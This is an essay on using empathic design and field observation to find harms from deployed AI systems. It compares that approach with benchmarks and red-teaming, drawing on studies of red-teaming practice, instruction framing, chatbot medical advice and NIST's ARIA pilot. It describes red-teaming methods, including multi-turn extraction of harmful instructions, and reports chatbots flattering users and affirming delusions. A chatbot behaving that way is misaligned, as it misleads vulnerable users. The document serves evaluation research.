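# Empathic design and field observation as a way to find harms from deployed AI systems

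## What empathic design is and what red-teaming does

Empathic design is a way of developing products in which developers watch people use a product where they normally use it, then improve it or create a new one based on what they saw. Dorothy Leonard and Jeffrey Rayport of Harvard Business School described the practice in the *Harvard Business Review* in late 1997, with examples from cars, nappies, office software and an operating room. Companies that build artificial intelligence mostly look for faults by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a system, and by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or produce something harmful. Neither method requires anybody to go and see how a nurse on a ward or a student at home uses the system. Whether empathic design could find harms that these methods overlook depends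 partly on what its inventors wanted from it.

### Why watch when you can ask

Leonard and Rayport grant in *Seeing Is Believing*, a version of the article that ran in *American Demographics*, that surveys and focus groups work very well when people already know the type of product. Customers could say what they thought of peel-away postage stamps because they had handled peel-away labels.

Asking customers about a product fails when they are so used to a nuisance that they no longer notice it. One woman told interviewers she had no complaints about the editing function of a software package. When she used it in front of an observer, she realised that the program did not wrap text around her graphics, which disrupted her work. She had been working around the problem and had never thought to mention it. Asking also fails when a technology is unlike anything people already know, because they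 have no basis for an opinion.

In empathic design, developers watch customers use a system in their own surroundings, during ordinary routines and for their usual purposes, and ask few questions. This watching is called field observation. Contextual inquiry, which Leonard and Rayport mention as a similar technique, adds an interview about the work while the person does it. In a usability laboratory, by contrast, the researchers supply the room, the machine and usually the task.

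The idea predates the article. A review in strategy+business of Leonard's earlier book, *Wellsprings of Knowledge*, mentions "empathic design" teams that had begun to employ anthropologists.

### What the watchers learn

Leonard and Rayport list five kinds of information that, in their view, traditional marketing or product research cannot gather.

1. Triggers of use, meaning the circumstances that make someone reach for the product. The brand manager for a spray-on cooking oil saw his neighbour spraying it on the underside of a lawn mower. The neighbour explained that it stopped the cut grass from sticking and did the lawn no harm.
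2. Interactions with the user's environment, or how the product fits into a household routine, an office or a factory process. Developers from the software company Intuit could see in people's homes which other programs ran alongside theirs and whether those programs got in its way.
3. User customisation. A maker of industrial equipment noticed that users taped paper labels to its machines, and built a flat protected space for labels into the next model. Japanese carmakers opened design studios in southern California because car owners there modify their cars so heavily.
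4. Intangible attributes, which customers rarely name in a survey. Consultants from the design firm GVO visited the homes of Kimberly-Clark's customers and saw that parents and toddlers both took pull-on nappies as a step towards grown-up dress. Kimberly-Clark launched Huggies Pull-Ups across the United States in 1991, and annual sales had reached $400 million by the time competitors caught on.
5. Unarticulated user needs: trouble that people have with a product without knowing that anyone could fix it, or without seeing it as trouble at all.

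Leonard and Rayport expect empathic design to help most with needs that users don't articulate. In their example, a Hewlett-Packard product developer watched a surgeon guide his scalpel by looking at a television screen that showed the patient's body and his own hands. Nurses walking about the room occasionally blocked his view for a few seconds, but no one complained. The developer began to think about a lightweight helmet that would display the image a few inches in front of the surgeon's eyes. Hewlett-Packard had the technology to make one, and the surgeon would never have thought to ask for it. The story ends with the idea, so it is good evidence that an observer can notice a problem that the people in the room have stopped noticing, but not that the helmet would have helped.

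### The five steps

Most companies that do this, according to Leonard and Rayport, go through observation, capturing data, reflection and analysis, brainstorming for solutions, and developing prototypes.

The first step is to choose whom to observe, whether customers, non-customers, or a group whose members play different roles in one task. Leonard and Rayport want a small team of observers from different disciplines, because people with different training notice different things in the same scene. At least one should have experience observing behaviour, and another should know well what the organisation can make. If a consulting firm does the work, some of the client's employees should go along. The people being observed should be doing what they normally do. Leonard and Rayport admit that few of them will forget a team is watching, but prefer a slightly stilted real setting to a focus-group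 room.

The observers mostly watch and listen, and ask only a few very open questions, such as "Why are you doing that?" They also take photographs and video, which keep details that nobody noticed on the spot. Nissan's American design studio had a photographer take pictures of people in their trucks. The designers were startled to see how little the owners used the trucks for the purposes in the advertisements and market surveys, and how many ate whole meals at the wheel or beside it. Pictures of backyard barbecues for Thermos showed women struggling with grills that suited men's height and upper-body strength. The industry had wrongly assumed that men did the outdoor cooking.

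Back at the office, the team reviews the material with colleagues who stayed behind. Those colleagues do not know, for instance, the reputations of the people on the video, so they look only at the behaviour. The team may well go out again to answer their questions. At this point the team tries to write down every problem and need it can find.

The team then brainstorms from its observations, draws possible solutions, and builds a physical prototype that team members and potential customers can react to. Both steps assume that the need is real, which is reasonable when a mistake only means discarding a prototype.

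### Follow Me Home

Leonard and Rayport's best-known case is Intuit, which makes the personal-finance program Quicken. In its "Follow Me Home" programme, developers get permission to watch first-time buyers start using the software at home. They see what else is running on the computer, which files the customer consults, whether those files are on paper, and how messy they are.

Accounts of how Follow Me Home began differ. Intuit's *Why every company should be doing a Follow Me Home* dates it to 1983, when the co-founder Scott Cook approached someone at a mall who had just bought a personal computer. Boxes and Arrows' *Designing for Harmony* describes Cook going to software stores and asking people who bought Quicken whether he could follow them home. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Scott Cook* (2019), Cook describes a different kind of test from the same years. When the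 program was half built, he invited women from the Palo Alto Junior League who had never touched a computer and told them to pay a stack of bills with it, without a manual. His team noted where they got stuck, interviewed them afterwards, rebuilt the confusing parts and tried again. He had learned the method at Procter & Gamble, his former employer.

That was a usability test, which could show whether a novice was able to pay a bill with Quicken. Because Cook had set the task, it could not show how people would choose to use Quicken once they owned it.

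Some Quicken owners were using it to keep the books of small companies. Leonard and Rayport write that Intuit's designers discovered this through home visits, and that it led to a new product line. Cook's account, in Stanford eCorner's *Savor the Surprises* (2015), is less flattering to the company. Intuit's first survey of Quicken owners, in 1984, asked where they used it, and half said in an office. Cook assumed they were taking their household bills to work because they had no computer at home. Every later survey gave the same result, and he ignored it for about five years. Finally he had people telephone some of these customers and then go and watch them. They found that in a firm of five or ten people, the bookkeeper is often a clerk or the owner's spouse who has never understood debits and credits, but who could use Quicken because it worked like a chequebook. Intuit released QuickBooks,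 its program for small businesses, in 1992.

So the company had learned the fact from the surveys and the reason from the visits. This qualifies the claim that observation can reveal things no questionnaire can. The company had the sign in its own data the whole time but explained it away with a plausible assumption, and people looking for harms should expect to meet the same failure.

Intuit continued the practice on a large scale. Brad Smith, then its chief executive, told Colvin and Ziegler (*Brad Smith*, 2014) that the company did 10,000 hours of these visits a year and that he did 60 himself. Observers look for a grimace, or a note the customer writes to herself, and ask about it later. Smith favored watching because listening to what people say they will do yields many "false positives", such as a January promise to go to the gym. In an invitation to accountants, Intuit compares its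 observers to a fly on the wall. But its more recent guide describes a video call with an interviewer, a note-taker and a prepared list of questions, which is much closer to an interview than Leonard and Rayport had in mind. None of these accounts gives the number of visits that found nothing, and most of them come from people with a stake in the method's success.

### IDEO

The design consultancy IDEO did much to spread the practice. In a talk recorded by Stanford eCorner in October 2001, its founder, David Kelley, said that companies ask people what they want, but "people can't tell you what their latent needs are". He said a remarkable share of drivers spill petrol on their clothes, yet they say no when asked if they ever have a problem at the pump. People trying out a remote control in a focus group behave sensibly, he said, but at home they lie on the sofa in the dark with popcorn and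 dogs running about. He argued that nobody who had seen that would design a black remote with black buttons. By watching children under five, IDEO's designers learned that small children grip a toothbrush in the whole palm and need a thicker handle, not the small one the designers would have guessed.

Kelley said that IDEO hired as many social scientists as anything else, including anthropologists and cognitive psychologists. In his experience, engineers dislike fieldwork because it is messy, and they tend to think they have heard the customer after a few telephone calls. Kelley and his brother Tom add in *Empathize With Your Customer*, an excerpt from their 2013 book, that usually every member of an IDEO project team goes into the field, whatever their training. By then the approach had reached a much wider management audience as "design thinking". In *Design Thinking*, a 2008 *Harvard Business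 Review* article, IDEO's Tim Brown put direct observation of what people want and need at the root of innovation.

### Benchmarks and red-teaming

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the word "benchmark" was first used in computing for a program that people ran on several machines to decide which one to buy. Modern benchmarks grew out of speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the American defence research agency, promoted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same well-defined problem and received a score. *More than Marketing?* (2024) explains that this approach was attractive because frequent and cheap measurement let researchers make improvements quickly instead of waiting for occasional evaluations. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that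 scientists now also use benchmark scores to support claims that the benchmarks were not designed to support.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency used red teams to find weaknesses in classified systems before a real intruder did, and commercial computer security adopted the practice. Hardly anyone in AI outside computer security knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

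The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of the people who built it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have made the practice too narrow, because most red-teaming tests the model alone and neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams to include lawyers, ethicists and subject experts, and to be involved from the moment a system is proposed. This would widen the search, but red-teamers would still be trying to imagine what might go wrong. That puts them in something like the position of Leonard and Rayport's customers, who could not ask for what they could not imagine. Red-teamers do find some surprises, but mostly they find the kinds of failure they looked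 for.

A pilot study by NIST (2025) illustrates the differences. One of its three scenarios was a meal-planning chatbot. In the part most like a benchmark, testers gave it a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers were told to break it, for instance by getting it to put a forbidden ingredient into a recipe. Another group did field testing, in which ordinary people use a system under realistic conditions, often with tasks that the testers set. These people planned a meal around their own dietary needs. They then answered a questionnaire about, among other things, whether the chatbot had given them information that conflicted with those needs and how likely they were to cook the meal.

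Nobody cooked the meal, but a field observer in the kitchen would have seen whether the person checked the label on the sauce. The questionnaire can also miss false answers that people believed. This is clearest in the travel-planning scenario, where it asked people whether the chatbot had given them travel information that was not factual, and someone who believed a false answer would say no.

### From a need nobody voices to a harm nobody reports

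The proposal, then, is to keep the watching and change what the watchers look for. The operating room shows how small the change can be. Leonard and Rayport tell it as a story about a surgeon's unmet need and a possible product. It is just as easily a story about a patient, because for a few seconds at a time someone was cutting into that patient without a clear view. The staff had got used to this, and no complaint would ever have reached Hewlett-Packard. An unrecognised harm is one that the person suffering it does not notice, or does not trace to the system, and a patient under anaesthetic is about as pure a case as one could find. (Whether any patient did come to harm, the story leaves open.)

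Leonard and Rayport's word "customer" does not distinguish between the three parties in that room. The user is the person who operates the system or reads its output, here the surgeon. The buyer is the person or organisation that chooses the system and pays for it, presumably the hospital. The patient is an affected person, meaning someone whose life the system's output changes, whether or not they use it. A person who claims a state benefit is also an affected person when an official consults a program about the claim. The distinction mattered little with Quicken, because the person who paid for the program was usually the one who used it.

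This is a bigger problem when the aim is to find harm. A company that misses a need loses a sale. Before he built Quicken, Cook interviewed people in the software trade and found that 65 percent had bought a personal-finance program but only 4 percent used one. The makers of those programs had already been paid and had no reason to visit their customers, but the customers could switch, and by Cook's account all of Intuit's early competitors eventually went bankrupt. A patient or a benefit claimant, by contrast, can't take their business elsewhere. Lawsuits and bad publicity make the firm bear some of the cost, but only for harms that somebody has noticed and traced to the product, and observation is meant to find the harms that nobody has.

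A company can even profit from a harm. Kelley and Kelley describe how the bank PNC interviewed young customers and learned that people with adequate incomes kept overdrawing their accounts because their bills went out before their wages came in. Banks were then collecting more than $30 billion a year in overdraft income. PNC built an account that warned customers of the days when they were likely to run short, and, by the Kelleys' account, growth in deposits made up for the fees it lost. Other remedies may cost money and attract no new customers, and a company that sends observers to look for harm has to be ready for that.

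The other difficulty is how much an observation can prove. Leonard and Rayport wrote that their techniques "contribute to the flow of ideas that need further scientific testing", and that a company should wait for that testing before it starts full development. Postma, Zwartkruis-Pelgrim and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges of Doing Empathic Design*, describe trying the approach at Philips Research, in one case with six couples who had small babies. They said outright that the results were meant to inspire ideas and did not represent any population, but colleagues kept asking for facts and hard claims based on large numbers of people. One asked, "How much do you actually cover now?" The project teams also tended to settle on small problems that users had raised most explicitly, although the exercise was meant to go beyond what users raise.

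Product developers can accept this because a focus group or the market will reject a bad idea that came from six families. But when someone reports that an AI system is hurting people, the developer will ask whether it really happened, whether the system caused it and how often it occurs. The five steps of 1997 include no procedure for answering these questions.

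## What laboratory tests miss and when a field study is worth doing

A field study takes weeks and asks strangers to put up with an observer, while benchmarks and red-teaming are quicker and bother nobody outside the company. Whether to run a field study therefore depends on which harms those tests miss and whether observers would catch them. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence about what laboratory tests miss, but much less about how well observers catch it.

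### What red-teamers look for

Testing a chatbot with adversarial prompts is a sensible way to learn whether it will explain how to make a poison. It is less useful for finding the harm that results when someone asks an honest question, misunderstands the answer and acts on it.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke bad output from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Twenty of the 22 thought of the work as searching a practically endless number of possible prompts for the ones that break the model. They seldom asked who would suffer from a failure, and tended to have a generic user in mind instead of, say, a teenager or an elderly person. All 22 had trained in computer science, 15 were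 doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about red teams inside the large AI companies.

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, many of them at technology companies. Few drew on any research about users. One firm recruited users, but it chose especially aggressive ones and used them as extra attackers. When asked whom the red-teaming was supposed to protect, interviewees gave answers that included teenagers, people who believe things easily, and "only consumers" of an e-commerce platform.

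Several of these red-teamers worked from lists. At one social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond it. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. This works for the terms on the list, but a chatbot that gives a diabetic dangerous advice in polite language would pass this test.

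Researchers who reuse a dataset adopt someone else's list, often without debating it. Ten of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did this. One of them found that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few actions in different words. Another concentrated on prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious to him. One interviewee instead collected ordinary users' attempts to trick a chatbot and then sorted them into six kinds of risk, which leaves room for a kind that nobody had predicted. His method is the closest in these interviews to field observation.

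Ren and colleagues also found that red-teaming comes late. Eleven interviewees said it began only after developers had built the software, and some said it started just before release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One red-teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders ought to win. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry. Field studies do not remove this problem, because a company that dislikes bad news from its red team may dislike it just as much from field observers.

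### What the instructions change

If red-teamers mostly find what they are told to look for, different instructions should produce different findings. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from just "make the AI behave badly" to texts of more than 500 words.

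They then took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets of instructions. For bodily harm, the vaguest version mentioned only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for steps for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five freely downloadable models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged whether each attack had drawn out usable harmful content.

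Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that left it undefined (15.1 against 18.7 percent), and medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (about 1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

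That seems right, though the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. The attackers were programs, and language models are so sensitive to wording that Feffer and colleagues call some effect of the instructions close to a foregone conclusion. Human red-teamers might respond differently. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts could explain the differences. Together, the instruction features explained only about 6 percent of the variation in whether attacks worked. The main measure was how often attacks succeeded, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about harms that no instruction mentioned.

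Red-teamers can test a system without posing as attackers. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), Draelos and colleagues ran a physician-led exercise that assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 questions patients had asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that some of the answers were problematic or unsafe. Using patients' questions is an improvement on inventing attacks, but each chatbot answered each question only once, and the exercise could not show what a patient would have done with the answer.

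### Harms that no single answer contains

An interaction harm arises from the exchange between a person and a system, and may not show in any single output. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety test, but over time the student comes to depend on the companion and makes decisions differently because of it.

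Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways laboratory tests can miss harms. Small effects add up, as when a manager repeatedly sees slightly biased suggestions while hiring. A warm reply that is harmless once can lead to an unhealthy attachment if a person gets one every evening. Some model behaviour, such as talk of having human desires, may appear only after several turns of conversation.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also object that most tests assume one universal user. Prompts usually come from researchers or online workers, and a model may treat other people differently. They cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. A tester who writes every prompt in Standard American English would miss this difference.

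Another objection is that the tests have readers judge whether a reply contains manipulative language, which does not establish that it manipulated anyone. To learn that, researchers have to measure what the person believes afterwards, what they decide, and how much they rely on the system. Ibrahim and colleagues do not conclude that every test needs live participants. Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in the output to an effect on users, a cheap automatic test can look for that pattern.

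Most red-teaming datasets cannot detect interaction harms. Nineteen of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested single exchanges, sending one prompt and judging one reply. Longer conversations matter even for deliberate attacks, because a model that refuses a direct request for bomb instructions may provide them piece by piece.

### Testing the model instead of the product

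Researchers like to test a model through its programming interface (API), which bypasses the public app, because a script can run thousands of tests overnight. But the company may add instructions, filters and other layers to the app, so the chatbot people use can behave differently from the model that was tested.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 behaved through the API and in the ordinary chat product. An AI model played the user for twenty turns, starting from one of fourteen opening messages about conspiracies, manic ideas and home-made science. The study ran each opening message with both models in both settings, for a total of 56 conversations. In the chat product, research assistants copied and pasted every message by hand. The assistants graded every reply for good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside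 help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat product, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat product behaved somewhat worse than the API. A tester therefore cannot correct for the difference by assuming that the API always makes a chatbot look worse.

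Conversations with the same total score could also unfold differently. In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Later suggestions are probably more useful to someone sliding into a delusion, but an average over twenty turns does not show when they were made.

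The sample is small, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The "user" was also a program, which at one point wrote that it was in an ambulance and then kept chatting. Both models are now old. Another result should worry field observers as much as laboratory testers. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API with tests that another project had run in August. Bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one in August, and good outweighed bad by a similar margin in October, although the model's name had not changed. Field observers see the real product, but only as it is that week, so they should record the date and the version.

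### When people cannot get the answer out

The best evidence that people change the result comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised study of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms at home.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The five options ran from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain each one. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults across the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this group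 searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and picked the best course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups did not differ significantly in picking the best course of action.

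That second result limits how much harm one can infer from the study. Deciding whether to go to hospital matters more to a sick person than naming the disease, and people made that decision about as badly with the chatbots as without them. The study is strong evidence that the models' medical knowledge failed to reach the users, but weaker evidence that the chatbots made anyone worse off.

In conversations with real users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of cases, well below their rate when given the full scenario, partly because users did not tell them everything relevant. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those.

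The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were right. Users had to choose among them and did hardly better than chance, as only 38.7 percent of the conditions in their final answers were right. One user trusted a suggestion because "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

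Bean and colleagues also tested whether a medical exam benchmark would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions covering the same conditions, and the models usually passed. But the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right.

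Then they replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. They were also oddly uniform, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of 30 pairings of model and scenario. Their success on a scenario weakly predicted how often real people would choose the right action, and did not predict how often they would name a relevant condition. These results weaken the case for using simulated users as a cheap replacement for real ones.

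*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a ready-made test case and what a patient actually says. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an old outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Benchmark questions leave out this part of a doctor's work because the question writer has already collected the facts.

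All three models in the study date from 2024 and are several generations old. Tests of newer ones show improvement but do not settle the matter:

- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. All three still rated some cases as less urgent than they were.
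- In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of people with lower back pain, both models generally did better when they received structured clinical information. Both were poor at spotting the dangerous conditions that back pain occasionally signals.
- In *MedPI* (2026), a benchmark with simulated patients, GPT-5 scored higher than most but well below what safe use would require.

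None of these tests had real users in it. A newer model that asks better questions could well draw out what a worried person forgets to mention, which would shrink the gap. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher benchmark scores would bring better results with users. The 34.5 percent figure may not describe today's chatbots, but a higher benchmark score is not proof that the problem has gone, since benchmark scores did not predict it in 2024.

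This study was a controlled experiment, so it is not in itself an argument for field studies. The participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for reading a description of symptoms that a doctor had already picked out, and they were told to use the chatbot. The gap might be wider in real life, because people must notice their own symptoms first, or narrower, because they know their own bodies and care about the outcome. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before release, followed by testing under increasingly realistic conditions.

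An observer in people's homes would have struggled to find what Bean and colleagues found. The observer would have watched somebody describe a headache, read a plausible reply and put the phone away satisfied. Without the correct answer, the observer could not have known that the reply was wrong, and without a control group, could not have known that a web search would have served better. When a researcher can write the task down and knows the right answer, a user test is the better tool.

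### Three kinds of test on the same applications

NIST has come closest to trying several methods side by side, in the pilot of its ARIA programme, which included the meal-planning chatbot from the previous section. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each was tested with fixed prompts (which NIST calls model testing), red-teaming and field testing.

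*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that the pilot's scenarios look tame because they are stand-ins for more serious risks. A chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a television series stands in for one that must not reveal dangerous information, since NIST could not reasonably give testers dangerous information. The meal planner represents systems that serve some groups worse than others, and a travel planner called Pathfinder represents systems that state falsehoods with confidence.

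Seven trained annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |

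Field testing appeared to expose more risk than the other two methods in the television chatbot, but less than either of them in the meal planner. NIST warns against comparing applications because each is a different product doing a different task. Comparing the methods within one application is more reasonable, but those numbers are not robust either.

The field-testing score of 4.29 for TV Spoilers is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the testers' questionnaires. The 5.00 matches the median of five questionnaire items. Testers gave the chatbot middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, and each of those items had a risk score of 5.00. The item on whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, the failure the scenario was about, had a risk score of zero. Using the mean of the five items instead of the median would have made the testers' part 3.33 and the field-testing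 score about 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score. The table therefore doesn't support a claim that field testing found the most danger in this application, since much of what it picked up was lukewarm opinion.

The annotators also scored how far each chatbot had broken its rules. TV Spoilers scored 5.40 in red-teaming, 5.00 with the fixed prompts and 3.26 in field testing. This is unsurprising, because red-teamers were trying to break the rules and ordinary users were not. The meal planner's high score in model testing may have a similar explanation. Its fixed prompts included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", while a field tester with no allergies could not run into an allergy failure.

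The scores also call for caution because they come without margins of error, and NIST lists better handling of uncertainty as future work. Red-teamers and field testers answered different questionnaires, and the fixed-prompt tests had no human tester to question. The annotators could read whole dialogues but often could not decide whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Before NIST calibrated their labels, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. The pilot shows that the methods can disagree about the same application, but it does not show which method was right.

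ARIA's field testing also differed considerably from field observation. Schwartz and colleagues describe "quasi-real world conditions". The instructions told testers what to do and effectively what might go wrong, because a tester asked to learn about a series without spoilers will watch for spoilers. The closest thing to natural use was a warm-up session in which testers could ask about any topic. NIST reached the applications through an API, and the plan was for developers to fit them to a common interface that NIST supplied, so testers did not see the product as customers would. Every application had to reset after each session, and the plan excluded studying users over longer periods. As with the meal that nobody cooked, NIST had only people's own predictions of what they would do next. Little was at stake either, since a spoiler ruins an evening's entertainment at most, and people will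 not check an answer about a series the way they might check a drug dose.

With a set task, every tester faces the same situation, so differences in situation can't explain a pattern across testers. Field observers give up this advantage, and they should do so only when they don't know what task to set.

### Deciding whether to go

A field study is worth doing when the harm depends on something outside the conversation, such as what a person left out, whether anybody checked the output, who else read it or what happened to it afterwards. Some of these harms, called workflow harms, come from how a system fits into somebody's job. For example, a clerk might stop reading the original letters because the system summarises them, and an important sentence missing from a summary never gets into the file. A laboratory test can measure the summary's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a clerk with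 a backlog still reads the letters.

A field study is also worth doing when nobody knows what people use the system for, as with the office workers who kept their firms' books in Quicken, or when complaints and usage figures show an odd pattern that the developers can only explain by guessing. Before starting one, testers should at least run their tests on the real product instead of the API, since this takes less work than a field study. Some developers also replay real conversations through a new model before release.

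A company that waits for a warning before going into the field will miss the harms that field observation is meant to find, because unrecognised harms produce no complaints. This is a good reason to make a few early visits even when nothing seems wrong, and to use them to find questions. A user test can then answer the questions that have a right answer.

Field observation is the wrong method for some harms. People planning a crime will not commit it in front of an observer, and researchers should not wait for them to try. A failure that affects one user in a hundred thousand will almost certainly not happen while a team is watching thirty. Before a system has any users, a team has to rely on red-teaming and user tests.

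ARIA cannot show which method finds which harm, and the other studies each tested one or two methods, so the pairings below are based on judgement. Most systems can cause several of these harms and will need more than one method.

| Kind of harm | Example | Method most likely to find it | What field observation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison | Red-teaming, in long conversations as well as single prompts | Very little, because people hide it |
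| Rare catastrophe | A system gives a fatal instruction once in many thousands of uses | Red-teaming and automated tests on a large scale, then incident reports after release | Almost no chance of seeing the event, but observers may notice that staff have stopped checking |
| Interaction harm | A user leaves out a key symptom and accepts the wrong advice | User tests with a control group, on the real product | What the person does after closing the chat |
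| Workflow harm | A clerk relies on a summary that omits the important sentence | Field observation and contextual inquiry | This is the main method |
| Slow cumulative harm | A student comes to depend on an AI companion over several months | Repeated study of the same people, with chat histories they agree to share | Little from one visit, more from return visits |
| Harm to non-users | A manager trusts a biased ranking and rejects a good applicant | Bias tests on matched cases, together with interviews of affected people | How much weight the manager really gives the ranking |

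## Choosing whom to observe when the buyer is not the user

Intuit's developers could find people to watch by waiting in a shop. Whoever took Quicken to the till was probably going to use it, and would suffer if it got the sums wrong. This does not work for software that a council buys for its social workers. If researchers ask the council whom to visit, it will name some social workers, quite possibly the keenest ones, and perhaps nobody will think of the families described in their notes.

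### Following one output

Researchers can avoid this by mapping the people around a system before they recruit anyone. The easiest way to begin is to pick one output and follow it. One example is a case note that a social worker makes with an AI transcription tool, which records a conversation, transcribes it and usually condenses the transcript into an official document. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre that works on children's care, Stephen Morgan described how his staff do this. Morgan directs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland. A social worker puts a phone on the table during a home visit. The council's tool, Magic Notes, fills in whichever template the worker selects, and the worker edits the result and copies it into the council's case system. The note may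 later come up at a planning meeting with police and health staff, or in a family court. Years afterwards, the child it describes may ask, as an adult, to read the file.

The map should include everyone on that route and record whether they chose the system, whether they operate it or read its output, whether the output changes their life, and what they lose if it is wrong. Losses need their own column because they can be hard to infer from the other three answers. Social workers, for instance, are users, but they could also face professional or legal action over a false note, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026).

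| System | Buyer | User | Affected person | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI transcription in social work | Council | Social worker | Child, parent or adult receiving care | The affected person, and the social worker who signed the note |
| AI note-taking at a doctor's surgery | The practice or a health body | Doctor | Patient | Mostly the patient, sometimes the doctor |
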